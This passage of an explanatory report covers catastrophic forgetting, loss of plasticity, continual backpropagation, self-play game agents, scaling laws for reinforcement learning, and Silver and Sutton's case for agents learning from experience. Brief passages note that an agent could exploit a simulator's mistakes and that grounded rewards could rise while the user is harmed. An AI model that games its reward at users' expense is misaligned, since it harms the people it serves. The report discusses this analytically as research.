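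Keeping tasks separate can weaken the benefit of learning them together. In the earlier example, separate pairs of weights would solve both tasks, with A keeping (0.5, 0.5) and B having (0, 0). But given the input (0, 1), which neither task includes, A's pair outputs 0.5 and B's outputs 0. The jointly trained weights output 1, the answer that follows from A and B together.

In the 1990s, French argued that networks forget largely because different items activate the same units, and he devised a procedure that concentrated each item's activity in fewer units. It reduced forgetting considerably when there weren't too many items to learn, but networks with such sparse codes were generally worse at handling new examples and telling items apart.

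The most popular current version is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds small trainable layers to a frozen language model. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an article for general readers, compares these layers to sticky notes in a cookbook and reports that each set takes about as much memory as a short phone video. According to the article, the layers suit small updates but can't handle larger changes in skill.

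An older result offered some hope that scale itself would reduce forgetting. McRae and Hetherington found that if they first trained a network on random samples from a highly structured subject, interference disappeared when it learned more of that subject. The new examples resembled those the network had already learned, so it needed to change little. Large pretrained language models ought to benefit from this, though they still forget when developers train them further on narrow material.

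### Networks that stop learning

Loss of plasticity, in which a network becomes unable to learn anything more, is a separate fault from forgetting. A network could in principle remember everything and still have it. Psychologists reported it around 2000, but it received little attention until deep networks had been in use for years. Dohare and colleagues at the University of Alberta, including Richard Sutton, gave the most thorough demonstration.

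One experiment used ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. Each task was to tell apart two of 1,000 categories, so one task might be to tell cats from houses and the next to tell stop signs from school buses. This allows half a million different tasks of about the same difficulty. For each one, the network made 250 passes through 1,200 training images and was then tested on 200 others. Since the tasks didn't get harder, any decline in the scores would mean the network was getting worse at learning.

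The best networks scored up to 88% on the early tasks. By the 2,000th task, performance had fallen close to or below that of a linear network, which has no hidden layers and can learn only simple patterns. This happened at every step size (which controls how far each update moves the weights) the researchers tried.

Forgetting can't explain the decline, because each test covered only the task the network had just practiced. A second experiment ruled out forgetting in another way. One network trained on five categories of images from the CIFAR-100 collection, then ten, then fifteen, up to 100, with all the earlier categories kept in the training data. At every stage, it was compared with a new network trained from scratch. The first network did better up to 40 categories, then fell behind, and at 100 categories its accuracy was 5% lower.

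The reinforcement learning results bear most directly on learning from experience. Dohare and colleagues trained a simulated ant-shaped robot to walk forward using proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that developers have also used to train language models on human feedback. When they changed the friction of the floor every 2 million time steps, the ant did well until the first change and then got worse and worse. With the friction held constant, it improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. By 20 million steps it was failing every episode. Researchers typically end such experiments at around 3 million steps, just before this collapse would appear.

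An agent's data changes even when its environment doesn't, because a better walker encounters situations that a poor one never reaches. According to Dohare and colleagues, the ant's performance collapsed partly because it forgot a good way of walking and then couldn't relearn one.

### What goes wrong inside the network

A network starts training with small random weights. Dohare and colleagues found that it gradually loses several useful properties of this starting point during long training.

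The most common type of unit outputs zero whenever its total input is negative. If that happens for every example, backpropagation passes no error signal through the unit, and the weights leading into it stop changing. In an experiment with up to 800 scrambled-digit tasks, as many as 25% of units stopped responding in this way. Weights also grew steadily, which tends to slow learning, and more of the units duplicated one another, which left the network with fewer distinct units to build on.

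These changes accompany the loss of plasticity but don't fully explain it. With dropout, a standard technique that switches off random units during training, all three measures were about the same as in ordinary training, but the loss of plasticity was worse. Adam, the usual method for setting the size of each update in reinforcement learning, also worsened the loss of plasticity, and about 60% of units died. Both techniques became standard because they improve training that happens once and then ends.

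On the scrambled digits, larger networks lost less plasticity. Those with 100 units in each layer lost the most, and those with 10,000 still lost some.

### Continual backpropagation

Dohare and colleagues proposed a small change to the training algorithm. Continual backpropagation updates all the weights in the ordinary way and then occasionally replaces a unit that contributes little. To decide which, it keeps a running score u for each hidden unit:

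u ← 0.99 · u + 0.01 · |output of the unit| · (sum of the sizes of its outgoing weights)

A unit scores low if it is usually silent or if the next layer gives its signal little weight. At each step, the algorithm works as follows:

1. It runs normal backpropagation on the current data.
2. It updates every unit's score and age.
3. When a replacement is due in a layer, it picks the unit with the lowest score, ignoring units younger than a set age.
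4. It gives this unit fresh random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero.

Because its outgoing weights are zero, the new unit has no immediate effect on the network's output. The age limit gives it time to become useful before the algorithm can replace it. Replacements are rare. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, the algorithm replaced one unit in a 512-unit layer about every 200 updates.

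The algorithm outperformed the other methods on ImageNet, where the network still learned well even after 5,000 tasks. On the 5,000th task, it reached its best accuracy in ten passes through the data, compared with about 125 for a freshly initialized network, though its final accuracy was only slightly higher. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, the algorithm eliminated the loss of plasticity and ended with 76.13% accuracy on all 100 categories. Combined with a mild penalty on large weights, it also kept the ant with constant friction improving throughout training.

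Simpler methods did well in some of these tests. The ImageNet network kept learning with just a penalty on large weights, or with Shrink and Perturb, which shrinks every weight slightly and adds a little random noise. Both methods worked only within a narrow range of settings. Dohare and colleagues concluded that lasting learning needs a source of randomness as well as gradient descent. That claim is stronger than the ImageNet result supports, since the weight penalty worked there without added randomness.

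All of these networks were small. The researchers wrote that systematic tests on large language models would have been impossible because a single training run cost millions of dollars. They also expected little benefit for a model that a developer trains once and then adapts to a few tasks, because the damage accumulates over many tasks.

### Testing language models

Several later studies looked for the same fault in language models. Farias and Jozefiak (2025) found severe loss of plasticity, but their model had fewer than a million parameters and was trained on artificial text. Cho and colleagues (2026) used models with more than a billion parameters but tested only eight tasks, which may be too few for the problem to appear.

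*Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) reviews this work and reports a longer test on natural text. Hernandez-Garcia also worked on the Alberta study. The researchers trained eight models, from 5 million to 314 million parameters (not counting the table that turns tokens into numbers), on a repeating cycle of English, Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian, with 5 billion tokens per language. After every cycle they copied the model, trained the copy on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese and recorded how quickly its loss fell. They then discarded the copy, so Vietnamese was always new to the model.

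At first, practice in other languages helped the larger models learn Vietnamese faster. The 314-million-parameter model improved by more than 1.5% on the researchers' measure and the 53-million-parameter model by 0.5%. Eventually every model started to get worse. The two smallest began to decline after the first cycle, and the 83-million-parameter model after the seventh. Larger models began to decline later, but doubling a model's size less than doubled the time it could keep learning well.

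Seven cycles are 280 billion tokens, or about 3,400 tokens per parameter for the 83-million-parameter model. Under the Chinchilla rule, the figure would be 20, and even the heavily overtrained LLaMA-3 8B had 1,875. A single pretraining run for a large model would therefore probably end before this kind of decline set in. A model that kept learning for years might reach it, and a larger model would do so after fewer tokens per parameter, because the delay grows more slowly than model size. It is uncertain how far these results apply to larger models, since the largest model in the study was about 25 times smaller than LLaMA-3 8B.

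Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also found loss of plasticity when the mixture of languages stayed the same throughout training. Shuffling the data, which prevents forgetting, apparently doesn't prevent loss of plasticity. The researchers saw dormant units, growing weights and attention heads (the parts of the network that relate one token to another) that had stopped doing useful work. None of these was a clear cause, and they did not find a remedy.

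### Is forgetting "totally curable"?

Sutton has since founded the company Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that learn continually. According to the summary in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he said in a 2026 podcast interview that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation.

The published evidence doesn't support such a strong claim. Dohare and colleagues, including Sutton, wrote that the algorithm in its current form "does not tackle the forgetting problem". Their experiments couldn't have shown that it did, because the ImageNet tasks rarely repeated and the CIFAR-100 network kept training on its old categories.

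The algorithm also leaves the main cause of forgetting in place, since it still applies the ordinary update to every weight. In the two-weight model, it would lower w1 to 0 during task B just as plain training does. It could even increase forgetting by replacing units that old tasks still need. A unit that only an old task uses may be inactive on new data, in which case its score shrinks by 1% at every step and falls below a hundredth of its former value after about 460 steps, making the unit a candidate for replacement. Dohare and colleagues suggest a longer-term score that would record which units had been valuable, but they had not built one.

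Related ideas could plausibly help with catastrophic forgetting. Lecture slides from the University of Alberta note that search methods, which try random variations and keep the good ones, are known to avoid it, though many need a lot of computation. Continual backpropagation adds a form of search to ordinary training that needs little. Sutton's proposed design for a continually learning agent goes further. As outlined in *The OaK Architecture* (2025), from the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii), every weight would have its own step size, which the agent would also learn. Weights that hold settled knowledge could then change slowly while others change fast, much as in EWC, but the agent would not need a record of where one task ends and the next begins.

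Separate step sizes would solve the three-weight version of the example by holding the first weight still and letting the third move, but they would not solve the two-weight version. Task B gives w2 no error signal, so only w1 can change, and whatever its step size, the model gains on B exactly what it loses on A. The model would need something more, such as more training on task A, extra parameters, or a record of how task A ties the two weights together, like the one in the full Fisher matrix.

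An agent that learns forever in a network of fixed size will eventually have to forget something. Sutton and Javed's big world hypothesis is that the world is vastly more complex than any agent, so an agent's approximations must keep changing. If they are right, a cure could at most make forgetting gradual and limit it to what matters least, as it mostly is in people. Nobody has yet shown this in a large network that learns hundreds of tasks in sequence without replay and is then tested again on the early ones.

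## 1992 to 2026: game-playing agents that make their own data

A program that plays a game against itself can produce training data as long as its developer pays for compute. Such programs are therefore the best available test of whether larger networks become worthwhile when data is no longer scarce. In 1959, Arthur Samuel described one that learned checkers, and since 2022 researchers have measured how the best network size grows with compute.

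### Backgammon from random moves

In backgammon, two players roll dice and race their checkers around a board, and each can block the other's pieces or send them back. The game has over 10²⁰ possible positions, too many to store the right move for each. In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro, a researcher at IBM, trained small networks to judge positions instead, as he describes in *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*. The network's input was the number of checkers each side had at each location, and its output was an estimate of the probability that White would win. Training worked as follows:

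1. The network starts with random weights and chooses the moves for both sides. After each roll it scores every legal move, and the program plays the one with the best estimate for the side to move.
2. After the move, the training program compares the estimate for the new position with the estimate for the previous one. It adjusts the weights so that the earlier estimate moves toward the later one.
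3. At the end of the game the actual result, 1 or 0, takes the place of the next estimate.

The rule for changing the weights w is

change in w = α · (Y(t+1) − Y(t)) · Σ λ^(t−k) · ∇Y(k)

where Y(t) is the estimate at move t, the sum runs over all positions k up to that point, and ∇Y(k) is the change in the weights that most increases the estimate for position k. Tesauro set the step size α to 0.1 and λ to 0.7. If the estimate rises from 0.50 to 0.60, training pushes up the estimate for the latest position, the one before it 0.7 times as strongly, the one before that 0.49 times as strongly, and so on. This is temporal-difference (TD) learning, which Richard Sutton had introduced in 1988. Only the final result brings in information from outside the network, and the rule passes it back through the game.

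The method looked unlikely to work, since games between random networks often lasted hundreds or thousands of moves, compared with 50 to 60 in normal play. But after a few thousand games, the networks had learned basic tactics, such as hitting an exposed piece. The best network, trained on 200,000 games, beat the commercial program Gammontool 66.2% of the time. Human beginners win about 40% of games against Gammontool, and experts about 75%.

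Tesauro also trained networks with the same inputs on a database of more than 15,000 positions from expert play. The best of these won 59.4% of its games against Gammontool and lost 55% of 10,000 games against the best self-taught network. It played more like human experts, but this often led to complicated positions that it couldn't judge properly. A network that learns from its own games at least gets practice in the positions its play produces. It also gets far more data, since 200,000 games contain at least 10 million positions, so the result doesn't show that positions from self-play are better than the same number of human ones.

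Larger networks played better but needed more games. Networks with up to 10 hidden units took about 50,000 games to train, one with 20 took 100,000 and one with 40 took 200,000, so the number of games grew roughly in proportion to the number of weights. Each game also took longer to process in a larger network, so computing time grew with the square of the network's size, from several hours to two weeks. Network size therefore grew with the square root of compute, as it does under the Chinchilla rule thirty years later. The match is only rough, because Tesauro recorded how long a few networks took to train and didn't search for the best size for a fixed amount of compute.

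Tesauro's TD-Gammon also received hand-designed inputs from his earlier program Neurogammon, so it did not start entirely from nothing. An early version had over 25,000 weights and trained on more than 300,000 games, or over 600 positions per weight. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) reported that a later version, with more training and a short search ahead, lost to the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point over 40 games. TD-Gammon also changed how people play. For 30 years, experts had answered certain opening rolls by leaving one checker exposed in the hope of gaining a strong point. TD-Gammon, having learned from its own games, favored a different move, and nearly all the experts switched after a few top players tried it successfully.

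### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

Dice made backgammon easier to learn through self-play. They force the network into varied positions, and because pieces normally move only forward, even random games end. Tesauro warned that in games without dice, a network might explore only a narrow range of positions and settle on a terrible strategy that happened to work against itself. Earlier self-play programs for checkers and Go had similar problems.

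DeepMind's AlphaGo, the first program to defeat a world champion at Go, relied largely on millions of moves by human experts. AlphaGo Zero did without them. Its network takes in a board position and produces two outputs: a probability p for each legal move and a value v, its estimate of the result on a scale from −1 (loss) to 1 (win). Each game then becomes training data in four steps:

1. From the current position, a tree search looks ahead along many lines of play, and the network's outputs decide which lines it explores further.
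2. The program counts how often the search tried each move. These counts give a new set of probabilities π, which usually make for stronger play than the network's own p.
3. The program picks its move using π, with some randomness so that games vary, and continues until the game ends with a result z of 1 or −1.
4. For every position in the game, training moves p toward π and v toward z by reducing the loss

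(z − v)² − Σ π · log p

together with a small penalty on large weights. The network therefore learns to reach at a glance the conclusions that previously took it a search. With the improved network, the search becomes stronger as well and provides better examples for the next round.

*Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) reports that AlphaGo Zero reached superhuman strength in a couple of days and about five million games. It beat the published version of AlphaGo 100 games to none. The comparison was less controlled than Tesauro's because the new program also had a different network and a simpler search. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (DeepMind, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which applied a more general version of the method to Go, chess and shogi without the game-specific tuning that earlier chess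 programs needed.

### How large a network should be

For language models, the Chinchilla experiments answered this question by training networks of many sizes with the same compute. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, did something similar with AlphaZero and Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Hex is convenient because the board can be any size. He trained about 200 networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and rated them with the Elo system, in which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. With perfect play set at 0, the best rating for a given amount of compute was roughly

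Elo = 510 · log₁₀(compute) − 430 · (board width) − 4,400

between the level of random play and the level of perfect play. Ten times the compute is worth about 500 points, and a player with twice its opponent's compute wins about two thirds of the games. Each extra row and column multiplies the compute needed for perfect play by seven.

Jones fitted no law for the best network size, but his results suggest that more data justifies a larger network only until play is perfect. On the 9×9 board, a network of 500,000 parameters could already play perfectly, so a larger one could not do better, however many games it played. By the formula, perfect play on that board takes about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations. For a language model trained with that many operations, the 20-token rule would suggest roughly 12 million parameters.

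Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, did fit a law for the best size. They trained AlphaZero agents on Connect Four and on Pentago, in which players try to line up five tokens and rotate part of the board after each move. They expressed strength as a number γ, such that the odds of one player beating another equal the ratio of their γ values. Two relations held in Connect Four:

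- With ample training, strength grew with the number of parameters N as N^0.88, so a network twice as large would win about 65% of games against the smaller one.
- With the best network for each compute budget C, strength grew as C^0.55.

Setting the two equal gives N^0.88 ∝ C^0.55, so the best N grows as C^(0.55/0.88), or about C^0.62. For Pentago the exponent was 0.63. With ten times the compute, the best network is therefore about 4.2 times as large, which leaves enough compute for 2.4 times as many positions. Larger networks also learned more from the same number of positions. As in Hex, the gains stopped when agents approached perfect play.

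By this law, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero were up to 100 times too small for the compute DeepMind used on them. Jones puts an open-source replication of AlphaZero for Go at about 20 million parameters, so a hundredfold increase would mean 2 billion. Neumann and Gros are cautious about this extrapolation, since Go and chess are far larger games and DeepMind used a different type of network. A smaller network can also search more positions before each move, which helps in matches with a time limit.

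The resemblance to language may come from the structure of the data. Games branch, so a few opening positions recur often and a huge number of later ones are rare. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) relates this pattern to the power law that word frequencies also follow. It adds Oware and Checkers to the games studied, and reports that the scaling laws hold fully in some cases and only partially in others.

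### Games without an opponent

A board game gives the agent an opponent of its own strength, and most tasks don't. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, studied three arcade-style games from a collection called Procgen, a one-against-one version of the battle game Dota 2, and a simple task in which the agent earns a reward for labeling a handwritten digit. Scores in such games rise unevenly with skill, which makes them hard to fit with a smooth curve. The researchers therefore measured an agent's performance I as the least compute that any network in the same family needs to reach the same score. With N parameters and E steps of interaction, their results followed

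I^(−β) = (N_c/N)^α + (E_c/E)^ε

where N_c, E_c, α, ε and β are constants fitted for each game. As in the Chinchilla formula, one term shrinks as the network grows and the other as the data does. Because compute is proportional to N × E, the best size grows as C^(1/(1 + α/ε)). The exponent was between 0.40 and 0.65 in Procgen and about 0.76 in Dota 2.

Except on the digit task, the best network for a given amount of compute was always smaller than for models that generate text or images, sometimes by several orders of magnitude. Hilton and colleagues suspect this is because rewards in games come long after the actions that earned them. They tested this on the digit task by making the training algorithm credit each reward to a longer and longer sequence of earlier actions, most of them irrelevant. The experience needed for 99% accuracy grew roughly linearly with the length of the sequence.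 For a network of the same size, efficient training took about 2,000 times as much experience in Dota 2 as in the simplest version of the digit task.

Their calculations also cover environments that take a lot of compute to run. If one step in the environment takes as much compute as running a network with N_e parameters, the total compute is proportional to (N + N_e) × E. A network much smaller than N_e is then usually wasteful, because a larger one would learn more from each step and add little to the total. This is a reason to expect larger networks for robots or other agents whose data is expensive to collect. Larger networks can reduce the experience needed only up to a point, though. On StarPilot, a side-scrolling shooter, the formula implies that an infinitely wide network would need about half as much experience as the largest one they trained. That is still about 10,000 times as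 much as a person needs, although people already know how to see.

In October 2026, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues repeated the exercise at Google DeepMind with more careful tuning, and checked the predictions (*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*). They used StarPilot and Craftax, a game of exploration and combat, and measured a network's size by the number of operations it performs on each frame, or observation. They used runs of up to 10¹⁷ operations to predict the best size at 10¹⁸, to within 3% for Craftax and 31% for StarPilot. They then trained a Craftax agent with 10¹⁹ operations on 135 billion frames. It scored 54.0%, compared with 20.6% for the best published result, which had used 4 billion frames.

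| Task | Exponent of best size | Size increase for ten times the compute | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting text | 0.50 | 3.2 times | Hoffmann and colleagues |
| Connect Four | 0.62 | 4.2 times | Neumann and Gros |
| Pentago | 0.63 | 4.3 times | Neumann and Gros |
| Procgen games | 0.40 to 0.65 | 2.5 to 4.5 times | Hilton and colleagues |
| Dota 2 | 0.76 | 5.8 times | Hilton and colleagues |
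| StarPilot | 0.44 | 2.8 times | Zheng and colleagues |
| Craftax | 0.43 | 2.7 times | Zheng and colleagues |

The higher exponents may be partly due to how they were measured. Hilton and colleagues compared snapshots from a single training run per network, much as Kaplan's group had when it found an exponent of 0.73 for text. Zheng and colleagues did a separate training run for each budget, as Hoffmann and colleagues had for text, and found an exponent close to 0.50. Hilton and colleagues thought the true exponent might be about 0.5 everywhere, but considered their results inconclusive.

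If so, the tasks differ mainly in how large a network they call for at any one level of compute. At 10¹⁸ operations, the 20-token rule gives a language model of about 91 million parameters, which is within the range of sizes that Hoffmann and colleagues tested. The best game-playing networks that Zheng and colleagues found at this budget compare with it as follows:

| Task | Operations per token or frame | Tokens or frames |
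|---|---|---|
| Predicting text | 550 million | 1.8 billion |
| StarPilot | 370 million | 2.7 billion |
| Craftax | 27 million | 38 billion |

The data in both games was unlimited, but the best use of compute was still a smaller network trained on more experience. In Craftax, the network used about a twentieth of the compute per step that the language model did. Larger networks become worthwhile as compute grows, but a network seems to learn less from a frame of play than from a token of human text.

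### When larger networks did worse

These orderly results are unusual in reinforcement learning. For years, researchers who enlarged their networks often saw no improvement or got worse scores. *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang and Bortkiewicz, 2025) notes that most papers in the field used networks of only two to five layers.

One likely cause is that the targets change during training. A language model learns to predict the next token, which is fixed in the text. In TD learning, the target is the network's own next estimate, so every update to the weights changes the target, the agent's moves and the positions it later sees. Tesauro pointed out that no theory guaranteed that this process would converge on a good solution. He also worried that larger networks might be more sensitive to noise in the targets, and that lower prediction error might not mean better moves. His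 networks still improved with size. AlphaZero may be less affected because its value target is the result of a finished game.

Loss of plasticity is another cause, since an agent's data keeps changing as it improves.

In the game Craftax, Zheng and colleagues found that a larger network beat a smaller one when trained with 10¹⁴ operations, lost to it at 3 × 10¹⁴ and beat it again at 10¹⁵. Early in training, agents of both sizes earned most of their reward by fighting enemies. They then discovered the entrance to the dungeon, which is worth more, and stopped fighting because they didn't need to fight to get in. The researchers conjecture that the agents had swapped one skill for another and so didn't need extra capacity, which gave the smaller network an advantage because it saw more frames for the same compute. They link this to "ray interference", in which one source of reward drowns out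 the learning signal from another. The agents' records of completed tasks support the explanation. The researchers also doubt that a single scaling law can hold for every environment.

Researchers have made large networks more stable by changing their design. Layer normalization rescales the signals in each layer to a standard range so they don't grow out of control. Residual connections add a layer's input to its output, so the error signal can reach the early layers of a deep network. Zheng and colleagues used layer normalization in both games and residual connections in StarPilot.

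Wang and Bortkiewicz combined changes of this kind with a different training signal. Their agents receive no rewards or demonstrations and learn to reach goals that the researchers set, such as a position for a simulated robot. They used contrastive reinforcement learning, in which the network learns to distinguish states that followed a given action in the same episode from states in other episodes. The right answer comes from the recorded episode, so the target doesn't shift as the network changes. With networks of up to 1,024 layers, performance on simulated movement and object-handling tasks rose between 2-fold and 50-fold, and deeper networks learned different kinds of behavior. This shows that deep networks can work in reinforcement learning. It is weaker evidence about very large networks, because depth is only one part of size. A network with 1,024 layers of 256 units would contain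 about 67 million parameters, fewer than the language model in the comparison above.

### Why self-play stayed in closed worlds

Board games suit self-play because a short program can simulate them perfectly. Jones ran about 32,000 Hex boards in parallel on a single graphics card and reached perfect play on the 9×9 board in under three hours. Tesauro warned in 1995 that robotics and financial trading would lack such perfect simulators. A trading program might have only a fixed amount of market history to learn from, like a model trained on a fixed dataset. A simulator of a market or a household would also have to predict how people react, and an agent trained in it could learn to exploit the simulator's mistakes.

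Easy repetition matters just as much. A robot taking ten steps a second would need over 400 years to collect the 135 billion frames that Zheng and colleagues used for Craftax. Many robots could share the work, but they would wear out and break things, and some mistakes can't be undone, whereas a game can be reset.

The rules also determine who has won, so AlphaZero's value target is correct for every finished game without anyone having to judge it. AlphaProof, a later DeepMind system for mathematics, has the same advantage because a computer can check a formal proof. The quality of an essay or a business decision, by contrast, depends on someone's judgment and may not become clear for months.

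Self-play also supplies an opponent at the right level. Tesauro's untrained networks won only about 1% of games against Gammontool, so training against it would have meant losing almost every game and learning little about which moves were better. A beginner playing itself wins about half the time, and its opponent improves as it does. Few tasks outside games get harder automatically as the learner improves, so designers of other environments have to create suitable tasks for each stage of learning.

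## 2025: the argument for an era of experience

In April 2025, David Silver and Richard Sutton argued in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that agents should now learn in the real world the way the game-playing programs had learned in games. Silver had played a central part in AlphaGo and AlphaZero and headed reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind. Sutton had introduced the temporal-difference learning that Tesauro used for backgammon, and shared the 2024 Turing Award with Andrew Barto.

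Silver and Sutton divide the recent history of AI into periods. Agents trained in simulators found strategies that nobody had taught them, but the agents worked only on closed problems with a precise reward. Language models trained on human text can attempt a huge range of tasks, but Silver and Sutton think the field gave up the ability to discover new knowledge in exchange for this breadth. They expect agents that learn from experience to have both.

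### Why human data would not be enough

Their argument runs as follows:

1. In mathematics, coding and science, developers have already used most of the high-quality data that could improve a strong model, or soon will.
2. Imitating people can make a model competent at many things, but it probably can't produce superhuman ability in important fields. New theorems and technologies are not in the existing data.
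3. A fixed procedure for generating synthetic data quickly becomes useless to a model that keeps improving.
4. Data from an agent's own interactions improves as the agent does.
5. Experience will therefore become the main source of improvement, and will eventually dwarf human data in scale.

Silver and Sutton cite no measurement for their claim about supply. The largest datasets of 2024 held at most a twentieth of the public text that Villalobos and colleagues estimated, so developers were not short of text overall. But Silver and Sutton mean text that would still help a strong model, a smaller amount that estimates of the total stock don't measure.

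The claim about imitation is plausible, but a model that has read about every field can combine findings that no single person knows, so it could surpass any one expert by imitation alone. The argument about human judges is stronger. Many developers train models on experts' ratings of answers that no one has yet acted on, and this training can't reward a good strategy that the experts fail to appreciate. For 30 years, for example, backgammon experts would have marked down the opening move that they later learned from TD-Gammon.

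The objection to synthetic data applies only to fixed procedures for generating it, and developers can revise theirs. In a 2026 podcast interview with the investment firm Sequoia Capital, Khurram Javed, Sutton's former student, answered that people then become the bottleneck, because someone has to decide which synthetic data is good. He gave the example of a drone that navigates by echolocation. Experts would have to solve much of the problem before they could generate useful data for it, whereas the drone could collect its own by flying. The interviewer, Sonya Huang, pointed out that the newest self-driving car companies train largely in simulation. Javed replied that large teams of engineers had to build those simulators and correct them whenever they failed to match the road. He accepts simulation but wants the agent to build its own simulator and correct it from experience. The self-driving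 case suggests that simulation can work when a company can afford the upkeep, but it is unclear how many tasks would justify the expense.

Experience improves with the agent only in some tasks, such as self-play, where the opponent gets stronger too. An agent that already books flights without mistakes learns almost nothing from its next thousand bookings, and would need harder tasks to keep improving.

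### How such an agent would work

Silver and Sutton describe four ways in which these agents would differ from the chatbots of the time.

The agent would have a long stream of experience instead of short, separate conversations. A health assistant, for example, could follow someone's sleep, activity and diet for months and adjust its advice to the trends. A tutor could follow a student's progress in a new language over years. Such an agent could accept a short-term loss for a distant goal.

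Long streams make learning harder because the agent has to work out which of its many actions led to a delayed result. Hilton and colleagues simulated this problem in their digit task. The classic remedy is a value function, an estimate of future reward that the agent keeps updating. A tutor whose student takes an exam in six months could revise its forecast of the grade after each lesson and learn from the change, as Tesauro's networks learned from changes in their estimated chance of winning. Silver and Sutton say long streams with incomplete outcomes will require new methods of this kind.

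Besides receiving messages from people, the agent would act and observe directly by running code, using ordinary software, reading sensors or controlling a robotic arm in a laboratory.

The rewards for an agent that learns from experience would come from measured consequences, which Silver and Sutton call grounded rewards. People can still supply them, for example by eating a cake and reporting whether it was good, whereas an expert who rates the recipe before anyone bakes it is prejudging the result. Other signals include exam results, profits, energy use and resting heart rate.

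No single signal captures what a user wants, so they suggest a reward function that selects and combines signals according to the user's goal. For someone who wants to get fitter, a simple version might be

reward = a · (fall in resting heart rate) + b · (extra sleep) + c · (extra steps)

where a, b and c are adjustable. (Silver and Sutton propose a neural network for this job; the formula is a simplified illustration.) Learning then happens in two loops. In the inner loop, the agent changes its behavior to increase the reward. In the outer loop, the system adjusts a, b and c according to how satisfied the user says they are. A small amount of human feedback could in this way direct a large amount of learning.

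The feedback in the example is limited, though. A month of sleep data is about 30 numbers, and illness, work and weather affect them as well as the agent's advice. The measured signals could also improve while the user gets worse off, for example if extra steps aggravate a bad knee. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that this method can't guarantee that an agent's goals match people's. They also claim that learning from experience has some safety benefits, but the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes disputes this.

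Finally, the agent would plan with a world model, which predicts the results of its actions. Before recommending a gym or a health podcast, the health assistant could predict how each would affect the user's heart rate and sleep. Silver and Sutton doubt that human language is the best medium for thinking. They also argue that an agent trained only to reason like people would inherit people's mistakes. An agent trained on the thinking of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, and one trained on the thinking of 300 years ago might have used Newton's mechanics. People moved past these ideas by testing them against the world.

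In the Sequoia interview, Sutton said the field had no example yet of a system that learned a model and then planned with it, though he allowed that there might be a counterexample. DeepMind's MuZero, another of Silver's projects and an entry in Sutton's reference list, is one. It learned models of Atari games, Go, chess and shogi and planned with them. Javed made the narrower claim that no system had done this with abstractions it discovered for itself.

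### Missing numbers

Silver and Sutton do not estimate how much experience agents could collect. To exceed the stock of public text, agents would need more than 300 trillion tokens of experience, each about as informative as a token of text. The closest figure they give is for the mathematics system AlphaProof, which started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by people and generated a hundred million more. That is a thousandfold increase, but in a field where a computer can check every proof.

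They also say almost nothing about how large the agent's network should be, remarking only that AlphaZero showed "potentially unlimited" scalability with network size, amount of experience and thinking time. Later experiments support this only up to a point, since larger networks stopped helping in Hex and Connect Four once play was nearly perfect. Any fixed game has such a limit, though Go and chess are so much larger that theirs may be far away.

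"Welcome to the Era of Experience" doesn't discuss forgetting, although data from a stream that lasts for years arrives in sequence, which is the order that causes forgetting. A footnote partly explains the omission. Silver and Sutton count any adaptation as learning, whether the agent changes its weights or adapts in context, so an agent with frozen weights and good notes could meet their description. This would avoid forgetting in the weights, but the notes wouldn't give the agent a use for more parameters.

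### The big world hypothesis

Sutton and Javed make a separate argument that bears more directly on model size. In March 2023, Javed presented it as the claim that, for many problems, the world is orders of magnitude larger than the agent (Amii, *AI Seminar Series 2023*, 2023). He and Sutton wrote it up in a short 2024 paper, *The Big World Hypothesis*. Sutton's simplest argument for it is that the world contains other agents. Two of the largest AI systems could not fully model each other because they are equally complex, and each is only a small part of the world.

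Sutton concludes that an agent should keep adjusting its approximations to suit the part of the world it is currently in.

A small example shows why continued learning helps. Suppose an agent can store only one number and has to predict a value that is 1 in some places and 0 in others, and it spends equal time in both. If it stops learning, the best it can do is predict 0.5 everywhere, with a squared error of 0.25 each time. If it keeps learning and moves halfway toward the correct value after each prediction, its squared errors each time the value changes are about 1, 0.25, 0.06 and so on, which add up to about 1.33. If it makes at least six predictions before the value changes again, its average error is lower than if it had stopped learning.

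An agent that can store two numbers and tell two places apart makes no errors and has no need to keep learning. If there are a thousand places, continued learning helps it, as it helps a smaller agent with two. Extra capacity and continued learning can therefore partly substitute for each other, and in a big enough world an agent benefits from both.

If the hypothesis is right, a larger agent can always do better, with no ceiling like perfect play in Hex, but the gain may not justify the extra resources. Suppose the hundredth most common situation comes up a hundredth as often as the most common one, the thousandth a thousandth as often, and so on. Each doubling of the number of situations an agent can store then adds about the same benefit but takes twice as many resources as the doubling before it. The useful size would therefore be finite, and it would grow as compute got cheaper.

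The hypothesis is a better argument for continual learning than for very large networks. The one-number agent did well by discarding what it no longer needed, so it could keep learning indefinitely without growing. Javed also concludes that no single system can learn everything and that there will be many systems with different experience. The agent he and Sutton eventually hope to build would have a trillion parameters. At 20 tokens per parameter, there is already enough text to train a model 15 times that size.

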